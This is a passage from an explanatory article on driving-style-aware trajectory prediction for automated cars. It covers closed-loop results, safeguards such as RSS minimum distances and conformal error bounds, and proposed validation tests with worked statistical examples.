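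Bouzidi and colleagues directly tested prediction of other road users. A version of Motion Transformer with 86% fewer parameters was less accurate than Wayformer on the standard test data, with a minFDE of 1.40 metres compared with 1.07. But with the planner that prepared for several futures, the smaller model had the best driving score of any learned predictor, 0.850 out of 1, compared with 0.837 for Wayformer. Out of 50 scenes, the car collided in one when using the smaller model and in three when using Wayformer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Higher accuracy didn't bring better driving in this experiment, but the results don't show that the less accurate model is safer. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so they couldn't react to the car.

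Consistent predictions mattered too, at least for the planner that used only the most probable path. Autobot, a lightweight predictor, often changed which future it ranked most likely, so the car kept replanning and drove jerkily. A hard style router could cause the same problem by repeatedly switching a driver's label between "cautious" and "aggressive", even if each expert's predictions were accurate on average.

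Planners need predictions, but making them more accurate can help little on average. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports closed-loop scores for PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The planner scored 41.07 out of 100 with no predictions, 92.84 when it assumed that everyone would keep a constant velocity, and 93.80 with perfect predictions. On 80 more complex scenarios, perfect predictions raised the score from 42.52 to 46.96. Even if a style label made predictions perfect, it would add only about one point for this planner in ordinary traffic. The larger gain in complex scenarios suggests that any benefit would come mostly in the unusual cases where a wrong label is also most dangerous.

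Average accuracy is also a poor guide to those cases. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) cites tests in which planners with strong open-loop results still collided in interactive scenes. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that training a model of the car's own path among simulated vehicles that react to the car cut collisions by up to 27.0% on nuScenes and 79.5% on a denser dataset, compared with open-loop training. Recordings alone evidently lack important information about how other drivers respond.

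*Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes judging predictors by how well a fixed planner drives with them. Style labels typically reduce the average error by a few per cent, which may matter very little by that standard. Bouzidi and colleagues found that driving with the planner that prepared for several futures remained robust until the average displacement error in simulation exceeded about 1.3 metres, and all six of their learned predictors had errors below that.

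## How can a planner stay safe when the style estimate is wrong?

Some style labels will inevitably be wrong, so a planner that uses them needs protection that doesn't depend on the label. Researchers have proposed several kinds, from keeping unlikely styles in the forecast to setting a minimum distance that no style estimate can reduce. All of them make the planner somewhat more cautious, and none covers every mistake.

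### Keeping the dangerous style in the forecast

A probability floor is a minimum probability, say 2%, that the predictor gives to the "aggressive" style however calmly a driver has behaved. The planner then has to check each manoeuvre against the aggressive expert's paths as well as the cautious expert's.

The floor's main benefit is faster recovery from overconfidence. In the slip-road example from the previous section, 10% of drivers are aggressive, smooth driving is 0.75 times as likely from an aggressive driver as from a cautious one, and the car merges if the risk of refusal is below 5%. Suppose the software observes three seconds of smooth driving and wrongly treats all 30 frames as independent. The probability that the driver is aggressive falls to 0.002%. The driver then starts closing the gap, which an aggressive driver is five times as likely to do as a cautious one. Without a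 floor, the risk passes 5% only after five such observations. With a 2% floor, a single observation raises the probability to 9.3% and the risk to 7.4%.

The floor has less effect before the merge begins. With a 2% floor, the estimated risk is 3.2%, so the car still merges. A floor would have to exceed 5.2% to stop it, and then the car would never merge ahead of anyone, however long it watched them. A sensible floor therefore depends on how bad a mistake would be in each manoeuvre. Where another driver's refusal to yield would probably mean a crash, a 2% floor may well rule the manoeuvre out.

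The effect of these floors also grows with the number of vehicles. If ten nearby vehicles each have a 2% floor, the forecast implies an 18% chance that at least one driver is aggressive, even if all ten have driven perfectly for a minute. The planner could limit this problem by checking the aggressive paths only for vehicles that its manoeuvre affects.

Published tests of a floor for driving style are hard to find, but a method from robotics comes close. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, shift their probabilities slightly towards being equal between observations, so that older evidence counts for less. One way to do this is

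p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε/n

where p is the current probability of one option, n is the number of options and ε is a small number. The result can't fall below ε/n, so with two styles and ε = 4%, the floor is 2%.

A floor doesn't help if the aggressive expert doesn't predict the dangerous path, or if the planner checks only the most probable path, as Pini and colleagues' planner does.

### A minimum distance that ignores style

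A developer can also limit what the style estimate can change. The estimate might affect how early the car slows down, how much room it leaves, or which of two gaps it prefers, while a separate rule sets the minimum safe distance. A wrong estimate can then make the ride slower or less comfortable but can't reduce that minimum.

The best-known rule of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the car behind must be able to stop even if the car ahead brakes hard without warning. The minimum distance is

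d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b_min, while the front car brakes by at most b_max. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while stopping.

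Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the parameter values to regulators, so this example uses assumed ones. Both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The minimum distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

Suppose a developer lets the style label change b_max, assuming that a cautious driver never brakes harder than 4 m/s². The last term doubles to 50, and the minimum distance drops to 15.4 metres. But the front car may still brake at 8 m/s², either because the label is wrong or because a cautious driver brakes for a child who runs into the road. In the worst case the formula allows for, the automated car would then hit it at a relative speed of about 12 m/s (42 km/h). Using style to add distance avoids this danger. The automated car could keep 50 metres behind someone who seems to brake late,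 and if that estimate were wrong, the gap would only be a little longer than necessary.

Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, RSS requires the rear car to keep its acceleration at or below *a* during the response time, then brake by at least b_min until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. This response provably prevents a collision because the distance was safe immediately before, and the same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe. With several vehicles nearby, the car can calculate an acceleration limit for each and obey the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the rule for motion along the lane and used a theorem prover (software that checks each step of a proof) to establish that no collisions occur.

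The proof assumes that the car ahead neither reverses nor brakes harder than b_max, and that the automated car can brake at b_min, which it may not be able to do on ice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest different values for different road conditions.

A more important limit is that RSS aims only to stop the automated car from causing a collision. A car surrounded by vehicles in the middle lane can still be hit, whatever it does. In a merge, the other driver becomes the car behind. The formula gives that driver enough room to stop, but the driver still has to respond. An aggressive driver who keeps accelerating to close the gap would be at fault under RSS, but the crash would still happen. RSS therefore protects much better against a driver ahead who brakes unexpectedly than against one behind who refuses to yield.

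IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, covers what behaviour developers should reasonably foresee from other road users. For common driving situations, it lists the aspects of their motion for which a safety model needs an assumed limit, such as how hard a car ahead may brake or how long a driver may take to respond. It doesn't set the numerical limits, so two developers can both follow it and still leave very different safety margins. Hard braking is foreseeable from any driver, which is a good reason not to assume a lower braking limit for drivers labelled cautious.

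### Widening the forecast when a driver departs from the model

A fixed distance doesn't help much with a driver who is about to do something the model considers unlikely. Fisac and colleagues therefore have the robot estimate how well its model is currently explaining a person's movement, and spread out its predictions when the model does badly. The probability of an action u is

P(u) = exp(βQ(u)) / Σ exp(βQ(u′))

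where Q(u) is a score for how well the action serves the person's presumed goal, and the sum covers all possible actions. The number β is the robot's confidence in the model. A high β concentrates the probability on the best-scoring actions, while β = 0 makes every action equally likely. The robot considers about ten values of β and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule after each observation.

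Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model of a cautious driver scores easing off at 0, holding speed at −1 and accelerating at −2. The probabilities of these actions are 95%, 4.7% and 0.2% with β = 3, and 44%, 32% and 24% with β = 0.3. If the software initially assigns a 95% probability to β = 3 and 5% to β = 0.3, it predicts a 1.4% chance of acceleration. If the driver then accelerates, which is about 100 times as likely with β = 0.3, the probability of β = 3 falls to 16% and the predicted chance of further acceleration rises to 20%.

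This reaction doesn't require an "aggressive" category or an aggressive expert trained on a handful of examples. It also works when the label is right but a normally cautious driver acts out of character. The method can be combined with style estimation, since Fisac and colleagues describe estimating β together with a driver's type, such as distracted, cautious or aggressive.

They tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with a simulated quadcopter flying to a target nearby. They compared it with the same planner using a fixed low β and a fixed high β. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three versions were about equally safe. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions came closer. The adaptive version also reached its target sooner.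 When people walked to an unknown goal, the distances were similar, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster.

These results are encouraging, but the setting was easy. The walks were recordings, so nobody reacted to the quadcopter, and people on foot move at about 1 m/s. The planner accepted paths with a collision probability of up to 1%, but it took the highest probability at any single moment as the probability for the whole path. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this tends to underestimate the risk. They rely on frequent replanning to compensate, which a car at motorway speed has less time to do.

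The method also can't react until the driver does something surprising. In dense traffic, this may happen only after the automated car has started to merge, when the method can still help the car abandon the merge.

Faster computation shortens the delay. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier versions had to calculate a probability for every place a person might be, so robots moved slowly and could handle at most two people. The new version draws many random samples of a person's goal and β, and simulates the resulting paths in parallel on a graphics processor. It updates its forecast 125 times a second, about 300 times faster than an equivalent method on an ordinary processor, so a car travelling at 20 m/s would move only 16 centimetres between updates. But the experiments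 involved a robot moving among several pedestrians, and the method still needs a list of plausible goals.

### Error bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction sets a margin from the predictor's past errors, without needing a model of why people behave unexpectedly. A developer takes K recorded cases that the predictor hasn't trained on, calculates the error in each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, the bound is the error in position 0.95(K + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, that is the 95th smallest. If the next case comes from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones, there is at least a 95% chance that its error will be within the bound, whatever kind of predictor is used.

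The planner can then draw a circle with this radius around each predicted position and stay outside these circles. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) used this approach for a mobile robot and a simulated self-driving car. The calibration can work well on average. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), conformal prediction brought the coverage of two versions of a motorway predictor close to the 95% target.

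A bound on prediction error can hold for 95% of drivers overall and still fail for every aggressive driver. The bound leaves out the largest errors, so it will miss aggressive drivers if they are the hardest to predict. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drivers are aggressive, with errors between 6 and 12 metres, while errors for the other 950 are below 4 metres. A bound of 4 metres then meets the 95% target but doesn't protect the car from the aggressive drivers, who pose the greatest danger to it.

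*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao et al., 2026) measured a similar failure on nuScenes. The study predicted vehicles' positions six seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and direction, and used vehicles driving straight to set an error bound intended to cover 90% of cases. The bound covered only 66.9% of turning vehicles. By contrast, calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore hardly changed the errors. The vehicle's maneuver mattered much more than the city, and the same may well be true of driving style.

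Restoring the coverage for turning vehicles meant increasing the radius from about 20 metres to between 30 and 37. A modern predictor would have smaller errors and need smaller circles, but the relative increase is still informative. The corrected methods also require knowing in advance how different the new cases could be from the old ones, which is largely unknown for aggressive drivers.

A smaller problem remains even when the mix of drivers doesn't change, because the usual guarantee is only an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected. Long and colleagues drew 1,000 different sets of 1,000 vehicles each, and only 55% of them gave a bound that covered at least 90% of the remaining vehicles. A slightly stricter threshold reached 90% in almost every draw and increased the radius from 24 metres to between 26 and 27. A planner that relies on one calibration set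 should use the stricter threshold, since the increase is small.

### Separate bounds for each style

The obvious remedy for uneven coverage is a separate bound for each group. *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (2026) describes the standard version, Mondrian conformal prediction, which sorts the calibration cases into groups and calculates a threshold from each group's errors. Aggressive drivers then get a larger circle, and the 95% guarantee holds within each group.

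In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) calibrated separate bounds for four types of driving scene in nuPlan. The areas in the table are averages over the eight-second forecast.

| Scene | Coverage, 80% target | Area, 80% target | Coverage, 95% target | Area, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 91.1% | 29 m² | 99.0% | 529 m² |
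| "Roundabout" | 84.8% | 41 m² | 96.5% | 390 m² |
| Lane change | 82.7% | 68 m² | 93.7% | 657 m² |
| Intersection | 83.0% | 303 m² | 95.8% | 1,313 m² |

Coverage is close to the target or above it in every group, although lane changes fall slightly short at the 95% target. Raising the target from 80% to 95% makes the region for a lane change nearly ten times larger. At an intersection, the 95% region covers about as much ground as five tennis courts, so no planner could avoid it and still cross. The predictor also returns several paths, and a case counts as covered if the region around any one of them contains the whole true path. The planner would therefore have to avoid the regions around all the paths to benefit from the guarantee.

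Shu and colleagues also estimate how far ahead each forecast remains usable. With the 80% target, they estimate 3.9 seconds in normal driving but only 1.1 seconds at intersections and 0.8 seconds in lane changes. A planner could use the forecast up to that point and make more cautious assumptions afterwards.

Grouping by scene is relatively easy because a map shows where the intersections are, though the labels can be misleading. The "roundabout" group, for example, consists of scenes that nuPlan tags as pick-up and drop-off areas. Grouping by driving style is much harder because a car can only estimate which group another driver belongs to. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025), a medical study that uses the same approach, gives the guarantee for a new case from a known group.

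Suppose the classifier labels 20 of the 50 aggressive drivers "cautious", along with the 950 other drivers. A 95% bound for this group of 970 can miss 48 drivers, including all 20 who were mislabelled. The guarantee is still valid for the group as a whole, but it does not ensure any coverage of the aggressive drivers in it. If the developer instead calibrates with true styles, perhaps from much longer recordings, the cautious bound is valid only for drivers who really are cautious.

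A planner could avoid relying on the style label by using the largest bound among the styles that remain plausible. If the cautious bound were 4 metres and the aggressive one 12, it would use 12 until the evidence had practically ruled out "aggressive". That is the safest option, but the planner would apply the 12-metre bound to most drivers for most of the few seconds they are in view.

Rare groups also need enough data, because a finite 95% bound requires at least 19 independent calibration cases and a finite 99% bound requires at least 99. The drone-planning study of Wang, Wei and colleagues had the equivalent of about eight aggressive vehicles. If each vehicle counts as one independent case, that is too few for a finite 95% bound.

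Finally, using the bound can change the traffic it describes. If a car leaves wider margins, other drivers will behave differently, for example by pulling into the space, and the errors measured earlier may no longer be representative. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) run the more cautious planner, record how others respond, recalculate the bound, and repeat until it stops changing. Their proof that the bound converges requires each round's change to be smaller than the last. If widening the margin by 1 metre widened the next bound by 0.5 metres, the changes would shrink quickly, but if it widened the next bound by 1.2 metres, the proof would not apply. In simulations with two and three moving agents, the repeated calibration improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. Nobody knows whether human drivers would react mildly enough for the bound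 to converge.

### Falling back on simple rules

A simple rule may predict better than a learned model in unfamiliar situations. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines Motion Transformer with a rule that every vehicle keeps its current velocity. For each scene, a router scores both forecasts and outputs the higher-scoring one. The router learned from comparisons of both forecasts with what actually happened. Its training began while Motion Transformer was still poorly trained, so the examples included many bad neural predictions as well as good ones.

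To create unfamiliar cases, they trained on one dataset and tested on another. The table gives the minADE in metres.

| Test data | Network trained on the same dataset | Network trained on the other dataset | Constant velocity | Router's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 0.41 | 6.85 | 3.27 | 3.05 |
| Waymo | 0.75 | 5.03 | 6.57 | 4.41 |

The router beat both of its experts in each direction, so it often chose the better one. A simpler router, which switched to constant velocity when three copies of the network disagreed, had an error of 4.19 metres on Argoverse, worse than using constant velocity every time. Disagreement evidently wasn't a reliable sign of when to switch. The learned router did make predictions slightly worse on familiar data.

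This experiment is now mostly useful as an early demonstration of the idea. Argoverse scenes contain only three seconds of future movement, so an average error of nearly 7 metres for the best of six paths is suspiciously large, and a mismatch between the datasets' formats may explain part of it. Even with the router, the error was more than seven times that of a network trained on the right data.

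Assuming constant velocity isn't cautious either, because it fails to predict when a driver will speed up and close the gap. The assumption may be more accurate on average in an unfamiliar city, but a safety fallback has to allow for such dangerous actions, even if this makes its average error worse.

A fallback can also replace the car's plan instead of the forecast. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) uses conformal bounds in familiar situations and a separate safe controller in unfamiliar ones. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer version for motorway driving. Its planner has three experts: a learned policy for long-term performance, a memory that reuses the previous solution, and a rule-based expert that follows the Intelligent Driver Model and a standard lane-changing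 rule.

The router decides how many candidate manoeuvres to draw from each expert. A learned model of the traffic then simulates the candidates, and the planner discards those with too much predicted risk before choosing among the rest. If the best remaining plans differ widely, the planner treats the situation as uncertain. During training, uncertainty shifts the router's target towards the rule-based expert:

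y = (1 − s)y₀ + s·y_rule

Here y₀ is the share of good plans that came from each expert, y_rule gives all the weight to the rule-based expert, and s rises from 0 to 1 with uncertainty. If the original shares were 70% learned, 20% memory and 10% rules, then s = 0.5 would change them to 35%, 10% and 55%.

Liu and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials of up to 20 seconds at each of three traffic densities. The table shows the share of trials without a collision. SafeDreamer is an earlier learned planner with safety constraints.

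| Planner | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 100% | 97.8% | 91.6% |
| SafeDreamer | 91.2% | 85.0% | 78.5% |
| Rules only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At medium density, removing the rule-based expert lowered the success rate from 97.8% to 85.4% and raised the average speed from 30.8 to 32.3 m/s. Giving all three experts equal weight lowered the success rate to 89.2%. The rules therefore improved the success rate, as did relying on them more when the situation was uncertain.

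The rules alone never crashed (last row of the table), while the full planner crashed in about one in twelve of the dense-traffic runs. The surrounding cars followed the same rule models with randomly chosen settings, which probably made the rules look better than they would on a real road. The paper gives no speed for the rules-only planner, so it is unclear how much efficiency the full planner gained in exchange for those crashes.

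Including a safe expert evidently doesn't make the whole planner equally safe. The rule-based expert only generates candidates, and the learned traffic model can still reject a safe one or accept a dangerous one. A minimum distance enforced after the planner chooses doesn't have this weakness.

### Does planning for the worst make cars too timid?

Allowing for everything other drivers might do can bring back the frozen robot problem. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that, with their own method, a robot that insists on absolute safety may be unable to operate if the forecast gives some probability to a wide range of positions.

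RSS has the same problem in dense traffic. The 40-metre gap in the example is a two-second headway, but the neutral and aggressive drivers in the study by Xu and colleagues preferred one second, so other drivers would keep pulling into the gap. Merging is harder still. If the human driver behind needs one second to respond and the other values stay the same, the automated car has to leave 56 metres behind it and 40 metres in front, which makes a gap of about 100 metres including its own length.

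Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that a driver who had to allow for the extreme worst case couldn't drive at all, so RSS assumes reasonable limits. If b_max were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. In the example, the distance would grow from 40 to 65 metres, and a lane of five-metre cars would carry about 1,020 vehicles an hour instead of 1,590. *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to driver assistance, also presents agile driving as one of its goals. This is a fair answer to the extreme version of the objection, but there is still a trade-off, because a lower b_max keeps traffic moving but means more drivers will sometimes brake harder than the car has allowed for.

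Another way to make the car less timid is to ignore actions for which the other driver alone would be to blame. The method in *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) calculates where other road users could go but leaves out such actions, on the grounds that avoiding every collision others might cause is neither possible nor sensible. But deliberately speeding up to close a gap could easily count as the other driver's fault. The method may therefore leave out the same manoeuvre that a wrong style label causes the planner to miss, and a resulting crash would be just as dangerous for passengers whoever caused it.

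A better way to shorten the distance is to use what the automated car can know with more certainty than another driver's style, such as the state of its own brakes, its tyres and the road. If it can count on braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum distance in the example falls from 40 metres to 22, without any assumption about whether the driver ahead is cautious.

A cautious planner can also make good progress. The adaptive quadcopter was safer and faster around the coffee spill. In simulations by Mustafa and colleagues, the safest planner on the slip road also completed the most lane merges. A car can also test the other driver's reaction before it commits to a gap, as long as it can still stop before the slip road ends. Stopping from 20 m/s with braking of 4 m/s² takes 50 metres.

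## How should a style-aware predictor be tested before cars depend on it?

No published standard appears to include tests specifically for driving-style estimates, but the weaknesses of existing predictors suggest six. Tests on recorded traffic are the easiest to run and should come first, because a predictor that fails them isn't ready to control a car, even in simulation.

### Compute labels only from past movement

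The first test checks for label leakage. The developer replaces everything in each recording after the moment of prediction with another vehicle's movement, then reruns the whole process, including smoothing, labelling and prediction, with the same random seed. The predictions should be identical. If any of them changes, the predictor fails the test, and its accuracy figures can't be trusted until the developer finds the leak.

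This test catches leaks that are easy to miss in the code, such as a smoothing filter that uses later positions. It doesn't catch thresholds or cluster centres fitted to the test vehicles, so the developer must fit those only on training vehicles and keep all pieces of a vehicle's track in the same set. The shuffled-label control can then show whether the labels help the model predict motion.

### Report results by style and manoeuvre

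Most recorded driving is too easy to be informative. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore looked for scenes where the car's path crossed or joined another vehicle's and both would reach the shared point at nearly the same time. They calculated

Δ = min |d₁/v₁ − d₂/v₂|

where d is each vehicle's distance to the shared point, v is its speed, and the minimum is over the whole scene. If the automated car is 40 metres from the merge point at 20 m/s and the other car is 45 metres away at 22 m/s, they are 2.00 and 2.05 seconds away, so Δ is at most 0.05 seconds. This method doesn't depend on how well any predictor did, so it doesn't favour one model over another.

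The developer should then divide the results by style label and by what the driver did. Here is an invented example with 10,000 merges:

| Style label | Driver made room | Missed by the predictor | Driver closed the gap | Missed by the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 9,000 | 3% | 100 | 70% |
| Aggressive | 600 | 6% | 300 | 15% |

The predictor's overall miss rate is only 4.2%, but it misses 70 of the 100 drivers who closed the gap after being labelled cautious. These drivers are the most dangerous cases and make up 1% of the total.

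The developer should also check calibration within each label. Suppose the predictor gives drivers labelled cautious a 0.2% chance of closing the gap and those labelled aggressive a 42% chance. Its predictions add up to about 400 closed gaps, which matches the actual total. But 1.1% of the drivers labelled cautious closed the gap, over five times the predicted rate. Calibration can't be measured among only the drivers who closed the gap, because the outcome is the same for all of them. For that group, the developer should report the miss rate and the probability the predictor gave to closing the gap.

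A predictor fails this test if any style group makes a dangerous manoeuvre significantly more often than predicted. It also fails if its error or miss rate for any style or dangerous manoeuvre is significantly higher than that of the same model without style.

A test should also measure errors throughout the forecast, not only at the end. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), the "intersection rate" of automated cars' planned paths, a measure of conflicts along the path, was 1.2% at the first planned point, 8.2% at 2.5 seconds and 3.5% at the endpoint. An endpoint-only test would have missed the highest of these rates. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* reports collisions and position errors every half second up to six seconds, which would suit style-aware predictors too.

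### Force the wrong expert

The third test measures how much harm a wrong choice of expert does. The developer overrides the router, runs every recording through each expert in turn, and compares the results. With soft routing, this means giving one expert a weight of 100%.

In the example, the developer would rerun the predictions for the 100 drivers who closed the gap after being labelled cautious, using the aggressive expert instead. If it missed 20 of them, the choice of expert would account for 50 of the 70 original misses. If it missed 65, the aggressive expert would be the main problem, since a better router would reduce the misses by only 5.

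The planner should then receive only the cautious expert's forecast for all 400 drivers who closed the gap. Testers should count how often the planner starts to merge, and how often a safeguard such as a minimum distance stops the merge in time. The system fails the test if a wrong expert is enough to cause a dangerous merge.

### Use another city's data

A style estimate may depend on the roads and recording equipment it was developed with. Bouzidi and colleagues trained their predictors on nuScenes, Argoverse 2, Waymo Open and Shifts, then tested them on 154,112 cases from nuPlan, which they hadn't used in training. They first converted all the data to a common format and sampling rate. Such conversion matters even more for style, because a different sampling rate or smoothing filter can change which drivers count as aggressive.

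The developer should keep the original thresholds and cluster centres. Recalculating them in the new city would hide the problem, because a rule that labels the most forceful fifth of drivers as aggressive will label a fifth of drivers that way in any city.

The comparison is again with the same model without style. Suppose, with invented numbers, that style cuts the error from 1.00 to 0.95 metres in the first city but raises it from 1.3 to 1.5 metres in the second. The predictor then fails because the style label makes its predictions worse in the second city. It also fails if drivers labelled cautious make dangerous manoeuvres much more often there than predicted. If either problem appears, a developer can process one city's raw recordings in both cities' formats to see whether the drivers or the data processing caused it.

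### Change the driver's style midway

Recorded clips are usually too short to show a patient driver becoming impatient, so this test needs simulated drivers who switch style at a random moment, or people in a driving simulator like the one used for DISC. The key measurement is the delay between the change in style and the planner's response. A driver who starts at the same speed as the automated car and accelerates at 2 m/s² gains 1 metre on it in one second, 4 in two and 9 in three. The system fails if it responds too late for the car to abandon the merge safely.

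The test should vary how long the driver behaves calmly before the switch. In the earlier slip-road example, smooth driving is 0.75 times as likely from an aggressive driver as from a cautious one, and closing the gap is five times as likely. If the software treats every observation as independent, one sign of closing the gap is enough to stop the merge after three observations of smooth driving. After ten it takes two signs, and after 20 it takes four. Tests that use only three-second clips would not reveal this growing delay.

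### Let the planner drive

The last test runs the predictor and planner together in a closed loop. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains why recordings can't replace it. A prediction changes what the automated car does, which changes what nearby drivers do, so each predictor faces somewhat different traffic. The paper also found a trade-off between accuracy and computing speed. If a style module adds a tenth of a second, a car at 20 m/s travels another 2 metres before it responds.

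Similarity to human driving can be misleading as well. In the 2026 study of endpoint-constrained planning, one driving model, VaVAM, planned paths closer to the human driver's in runs that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres away) than in runs that succeeded (2.0 metres). Open-loop collision scores aren't sufficient evidence either. Across the eight driving systems that Wang and colleagues compared, the collision part of the open-loop score had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop performance, which could easily be chance with so few systems. The correlation for the progress part was 0.83.

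The essential test compares the style-aware planner with the same planner given no style estimate, using the same scenes and random seeds. Testing a version with shuffled style labels and, in simulation, a version given each driver's true style helps explain the result. Any planner can reduce collisions by waiting longer, so the developer should compare the versions at several levels of caution. The style-aware version fails if it causes more collisions or forces other drivers to brake hard more often, even if it merges sooner. If it is equally safe but saves no time, the developer has no reason to use it.

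Suppose a planner collides in 1% of difficult merges without style-aware predictions and in 2% with them. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 2,300 independent runs of each version. Testing both versions in matched scenes may reduce that number, but the 20 runs per scenario or 50 scenes used in recent closed-loop studies are far too few.

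### How many encounters are enough?

Showing that failures are very rare takes far more data. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent encounters is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a predictor fails at a rate of p per encounter, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent encounters falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n such encounters without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

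A rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 encounters without a failure. If the developer needs to show this for a style seen in 2% of encounters, the total is 30,000 / 0.02, or 1.5 million. Allowing for a failure or two makes the test longer:

| Failures allowed | Upper limit on the rate | Encounters with that style | Encounters in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 | 2.4 million |
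| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 | 3.1 million |

The developer has to choose the row before the test starts. Extending the test after each failure until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

The shortest test, which allows no failures in 30,000 encounters, is also very hard to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the maximum allowed, would pass only 22% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, it would pass 74% of the time.

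Repeated encounters with the same driver add less information than encounters with different drivers. If 10 encounters with each driver had a correlation of 0.5, the developer would need about 5.5 times as many encounters, or 165,000 with that style. If the developer uses the style classifier being tested to find aggressive drivers, the sample leaves out every aggressive driver it labels cautious, and those are the most important cases to test. The labels have to come from another source, such as much longer observation of the same drivers.

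If a test car has 20 relevant encounters an hour, the 1.5 million encounters would take 75,000 hours, or 75 days for 100 cars driving ten hours a day. A large robotaxi company could manage that, but it would expose the public to an unproven system, and strictly it would have to start again after any change to the predictor or planner.

Near misses can provide evidence sooner than crashes because they are more common. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises research on an American dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, which the European Commission presented to a UN working group in October 2026. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883. This means that a randomly chosen crash would look riskier than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision had an AUC of 0.832.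 These measures are useful for finding problems early, but they are not accurate enough to replace counting failures.

### Simulated drivers have to be realistic

Simulation makes these numbers manageable because it can run thousands of merges at once without endangering anyone. It can also repeat a scene exactly with a different predictor. The developer knows each simulated driver's true style, which a recording of a stranger cannot provide.

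But 30,000 simulated encounters put an upper limit on the failure rate only for the simulated drivers. Suppose real aggressive drivers refuse to yield in 60% of encounters, but simulated ones refuse in only 6%. If the planner fails only when a driver refuses, and each refusal is as likely to cause a failure on the road as in simulation, a simulated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a real rate of 1 in 1,000.

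Replayed recordings can't test whether a driver will make room for the automated car, because the recorded vehicles don't react to it. Bouzidi and colleagues used them so that every predictor faced identical traffic, which is reasonable for comparing predictors. The nuPlan simulator can also use drivers who react according to the Intelligent Driver Model, but a style estimator that relies on the same formula will look much better in that simulation than it would on a real road.

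A developer should therefore check each style of simulated driver separately against recordings that weren't used to build it. A good start is to use the interaction measures that Hu and colleagues used for their simulated drivers, such as time to collision and how long an adjustment lasts. The check has to include rare, forceful behaviour, because a simulator can match average traffic well even if it has no drivers who close gaps.

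Regulators also use models of human drivers. An annex to UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, describes two. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) question how competent and careful these models are.

Waymo (2026) announced a newer model of this kind, ReD (Reference Driver), in June 2026. It simulates how a careful, competent driver would try to avoid a crash. It continually updates its estimates of what other road users intend, then brakes, swerves or does both. Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, focused on when a driver would react, while ReD also covers what the driver would do, including slowing down before a conflict begins.

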